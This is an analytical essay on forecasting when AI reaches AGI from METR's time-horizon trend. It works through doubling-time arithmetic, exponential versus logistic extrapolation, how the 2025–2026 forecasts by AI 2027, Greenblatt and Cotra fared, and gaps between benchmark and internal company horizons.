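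Kwa and colleagues drew a much narrower conclusion from METR's trend. In 2025 they extended the trend to a time horizon of one work month (167 hours) and estimated that AI would reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They wrote that AI could by then automate many software tasks that take people a month, if results on METR's tasks carry over to real software work. They did not say that such an AI would be AGI.

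### How much the date moves

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait is:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Getting from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8 doublings. The table shows how long that takes at three of METR's doubling times, and what happens if we start from either end of the model's 95% range instead:

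| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | 7-month doubling | 4.3-month doubling | 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 35 months | 21 months | 18 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 27 months | 16 months | 14 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 9 months | 6 months | 5 months |

The same checkpoint therefore gives dates from July 2026 to early 2029. The earliest date has passed, and in its November update, METR estimated the best models' time horizon at about a working week, well short of a month.

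An error in the doubling time changes the projected wait proportionally, so it matters more for distant targets. An error that scales every horizon by the same factor shifts the projected date by a fixed number of doublings. If all of METR's human times were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the large systematic error ErnestScribbler considered, the date would move by about 5 months at a doubling time of 4.3 months. The changes of less than 10% that ErnestScribbler found in the doubling time would move it by less than 2 months.

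Kwa and colleagues also trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ a lot in difficulty for AI, so a suite with many tasks that are easy for AI lengthens every model's horizon. Much of that error cancels when we compare models. Even if every measured horizon were ten times too long, models would reach a given horizon 3.3 doublings later than projected, or about 14 months later if horizons double every 4.3 months.

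A horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 is 2.1 doublings short of a work month. Those doublings take about 7 months at the latest doubling time and 14 at the original one, giving dates between mid-2027 and early 2028. Both dates are earlier than the range Kwa and colleagues published, because the horizon has grown faster than their long-run trend.

### Which curve to extend

These calculations assume exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

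Growth could also be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Then *n* doublings take

4.3 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

For the 3.8 doublings from 12 hours to a work month, this gives 14 months instead of 16, a small difference. But ten doublings take 28 months instead of 43, and after 43 months the formula gives an infinite horizon.

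An infinite horizon means that success no longer depends on how long a task is. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives a reason to expect something like this eventually. People who can handle a project of several months have the skills for one that takes years, whereas the skills for a day's or a week's work aren't enough for several months. An AI that acquired those general skills could quickly progress from tasks that take months to ones that take years. Greenblatt expects this to happen at longer task lengths for AI than for people, and doubts that the effect will matter much before AI can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability.

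The other reason is that AI may speed up the research that improves it. According to Mowshowitz, METR assessed Anthropic and found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted details about bottlenecks, so outsiders can do little to check this finding.

Growth could instead level off. A common formula for this is the logistic curve:

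horizon = K / (1 + (K / H₀ − 1) × 2^(−t / T))

K is the ceiling, H₀ is today's horizon, *t* is the time from now and T is the doubling time when the horizon is far below the ceiling. In that range, we can ignore both 1s in the denominator. K then cancels, leaving an ordinary exponential, H₀ × 2^(t / T), so early data contain almost no information about the ceiling.

This table assumes a horizon of 12 hours today and a doubling time of 4.3 months:

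| Ceiling | A year ago | Today | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 hours | 12 hours | 575 hours | 3,976 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 1.8 hours | 12 hours | 368 hours | 801 hours |
| 100 hours | 1.9 hours | 12 hours | 87 hours | 98 hours |

A 100-hour ceiling on the time horizon would change last year's value by only 11%, which is small relative to the uncertainty in the estimates, since the top of Claude Opus 4.6's range is 12 times the bottom. Three years from now, the same ceiling would make the horizon 40 times shorter than it would be without one. METR says it does not fit a logistic curve because small differences in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes" and because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down.

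Another nine months of data would barely help tell the two curves apart. If both start in February 2026, the one with no ceiling reaches 51 hours in November and the one with a 100-hour ceiling reaches 37, so a measurement of about 40 hours would fit either.

Epoch AI tests each curve on later results, which is better than choosing the curve closest to the existing points, because a flexible curve can always get close to those. But this only tests how well a curve predicts the next few months, and a ceiling several years away has almost no effect on results in that period.

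Forecasters therefore have to argue about what causes the growth. In early 2026, one analyst attributed the fast growth since 2024 to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. A company can't keep multiplying this training so quickly once it takes up a large share of the company's computing power, so the analyst expected the doubling time to return to seven months during 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure of 3.6 months suggests this hadn't happened by late 2026, though it could still happen in 2027.

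Greenblatt likewise expected growth in computing power to start slowing around 2029. With such a slowdown, the horizon would keep growing but take longer to double. This would affect forecasts for the 2030s much more than those for next year.

### How earlier forecasts did

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Growth at the 2019–2025 rate would have given somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end. Cotra raised that to a median of 24 hours, in case the recent speed-up was real, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. In early March, after METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end horizon would be over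 100 hours.

Faisal reports the November result as about a work week, which is near the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess. That guess may still turn out to be close, because Claude Fable 5.2 is 5 ECI points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that reached a work week. Epoch's rule of thumb equates 5 points with one doubling, which would put Claude Fable 5.2 at about 80 hours, though the conversion is rough.

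Most of the error in the January forecast came from the growth rate. The same five-hour starting point with the 4.3-month doubling time gives about 35 hours for November 2026.

In August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt forecast that the horizon would double about every 170 days and reach two weeks of work around the start of 2028. From GPT-5's original horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, that rate gives about 16 hours for November 2026, less than half of what METR reported. Changes to METR's tasks explain part of the gap. METR later raised GPT-5's horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes, and the same rate gives 24 hours from that starting point.

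In the same article, Greenblatt lowered the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. This was mainly because 2025 had brought steady progress without a leap. One reader asked whether this put too much weight on a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run. Nobody can score those probabilities yet, but the horizon has since grown faster than Greenblatt expected then.

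AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, forecast faster progress than occurred. It includes a faster-than-exponential curve for the time horizon, which a commenter replying to tdo read as reaching four hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes on METR's newer suite. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so its 80% horizon was probably between 53 and 80 minutes. The curve was therefore too high by a factor of about 3 to 4.5. Another commenter noted that the scenario had also expected a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%.

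By another measure, AI 2027 predicted progress that was too slow. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which Mowshowitz says is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Someone could therefore cite AI 2027 as a failed forecast or a successful one, depending on which of its predictions they check.

| Forecast | Prediction for the horizon | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
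| AI 2027 | 4 hours at 80% reliability, end of 2025 | 3 to 4.5 times too long |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | about 16 hours in November 2026, from the stated doubling time | 2.6 times too short |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | 1.7 times too short by November |
| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | at least 2.5 times METR's November result |

All four forecasts were accurate to within a factor of five, or 8 to 10 months of progress at recent growth rates. That is a good record for a quantity that grows about tenfold a year. But the forecasts covered less than two years and predicted the same measure they started from, so their success is weak evidence about when a system will be AGI.

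### Whether the trend carries over to other work

METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in the November update useful, but models are getting better at designing them. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised that the models fell short on open-ended work, and welcomed METR's move toward testing it.

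Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. In his view, the usual training methods still work on such tasks but take longer, and skills that models learn on checkable tasks carry over to others. He expects four more years of existing trends to make AI superhuman at many of these tasks.

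A forecast depends heavily on whether other kinds of work only lag behind software or also improve more slowly. Suppose the software horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, and another kind of work is two years behind. Two years is 6.7 doublings, so the horizon for that work is about 24 minutes. It will reach a work month in 31 months if it grows at the same rate as software, or in 63 months if each doubling takes twice as long.

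The time horizons METR estimated for computer use in 2025 were growing about as fast as those for software, which supports a constant lag. The 40- to 100-fold gap between them is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at one doubling every 4.3 months, which agrees with Todd's estimate. But programs can still check the answers to the computer-use tasks, so these tasks don't show how fast judgment is improving.

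Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Research taste means knowing which experiments are worth running, so slower progress in it could delay the automation of AI research. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. A forecaster can measure a lag with one test but needs several comparable tests over time to measure a rate of improvement, and few tests of judgment have existed long enough for that.

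### Figures from inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents and how the agents affect their output. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

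That variation makes a single internal horizon hard to interpret. If the two kinds of task were equally long, and success fell with length as it did for GPT-5 on METR's suite, the gap between 79% and 25% would correspond to a 20-fold difference in horizon. A company could therefore lengthen or shorten its measured horizon by changing the mix of work it gives agents.

The 46% figure also allows a rough check of Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmark-based and internal horizons at OpenAI, and of his September estimate of about 12 minutes for the internal 80% horizon. If we treat the two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and again use GPT-5's curve, a 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes, roughly twice Naam's estimate. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes would require success to fall more gradually with task length (a β of 0.4 instead of 0.56),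 which is plausible for messy work where length is only one source of difficulty. Since the two figures may also describe different models, they agree fairly well.

The same check suggests that the gap is smaller at lower reliability. A 50% horizon of 2.3 hours is about 17 times shorter than the work week that METR reported in November. A flatter curve shortens the 80% horizon the most, because models then fail fairly often even on short tasks.

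For Google, Naam used the Gemini 4 model card, which describes the model's abilities and limits. He found a 41-fold gap for the same model and a September horizon of about 9 minutes. Similar results from two companies make it less likely that the gap is peculiar to OpenAI's tasks, but they don't rule out a cause that both companies share, such as basing human times on employees who know the code well.

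Naam discusses three objections. One is that some of the assigned tasks may be impossible. Another is that the ECI may not be a good basis for estimating the METR-style horizons, which he inferred from it. The check above doesn't depend on the ECI at the 50% level and still finds a large gap.

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could partly explain the two larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which compare the best model from any company with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, which involves only OpenAI's models. Naam adds that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its agents do better on real work.

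He also compared the companies' figures with AI 2027, whose horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. These ratios make the scenario look much less accurate than it does on benchmarks, partly because they compare a curve based on METR's tidy tasks with figures from messy internal tasks.

A constant 33-fold gap implies an 18-month lag, but part of that gap may come from how human times were measured. If unfamiliarity with the code made METR's human times 5 to 18 times as long as an employee's, the lag would shrink to between 3 and 10 months. But if the gap is growing, as Naam argues, forecasters could not add a fixed delay and would need a separate growth rate for real work.

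### The missing endpoint

Even with a perfect trend, we can't extrapolate to AGI without a score that marks it, and neither the ECI nor the time horizon has an agreed one. If we extend the ECI's frontier trend of 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5.2's 174, it reaches 200 in about 22 months, but a score of 200 has no established link to AGI. We can't use a person's ECI as the threshold either, because people don't fit on the same single scale as the models.

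One could set an ECI threshold for AGI by choosing a time horizon and converting it to an ECI score. If GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 corresponds to a work week, a work month corresponds to about 179 by Epoch's rule of thumb. But one would still have to decide which time horizon counts as AGI.

Hours of human work at least have a meaning outside the test, so people can propose targets that sound sensible. Here are four, starting from 40 hours at 50% reliability:

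| Target | Doublings needed | 3.6-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, 50% reliability | 1.0 | 4 months | 7 months |
| One month, 50% reliability | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| One month, 80% reliability | 4.4 | 16 months | 31 months |
| One year, 50% reliability | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |

The 80% row assumes that the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon. Requiring 80% reliability more than doubles the wait for a month-long horizon, and an employer might reasonably require higher reliability than that.

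There are arguments for both shorter and longer targets. If Cotra is right that most very long software projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could take on projects of almost any size, and a one-year target would be needlessly demanding. Greenblatt thinks the 80%-reliability horizon will no longer have a clear meaning beyond one month, so the measure may become least informative in the range where people want to set the target.

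Reaching a target would also leave much of AI research to be automated. Greenblatt's median estimate is that research engineering would be fully automated about two years after AI reaches 80% reliability on month-long benchmark tasks, even with AI speeding up the work. Automating the rest of AI research might then take another 3 to 18 months. Adding these estimates to the 16 months in the table puts the full automation of AI research about 3.5 to 5 years away. More than half of that time comes from Greenblatt's judgment about how long the steps after the benchmark target would take.

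An AI that automated AI research might not meet every definition of AGI. To count as AGI on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, for example, it would also need to process images and sound and remember things from one day to the next.

That scale does have an endpoint, 100%, but only two checkpoints. A straight line from GPT-4's 27% through GPT-5's 57% reaches 100% around January 2029. This assumes all remaining points are equally easy to gain, although ten of them are for storing long-term memories, where both models scored zero. The two scores give no rate of progress for that ability, so they can't show when a model will have it.
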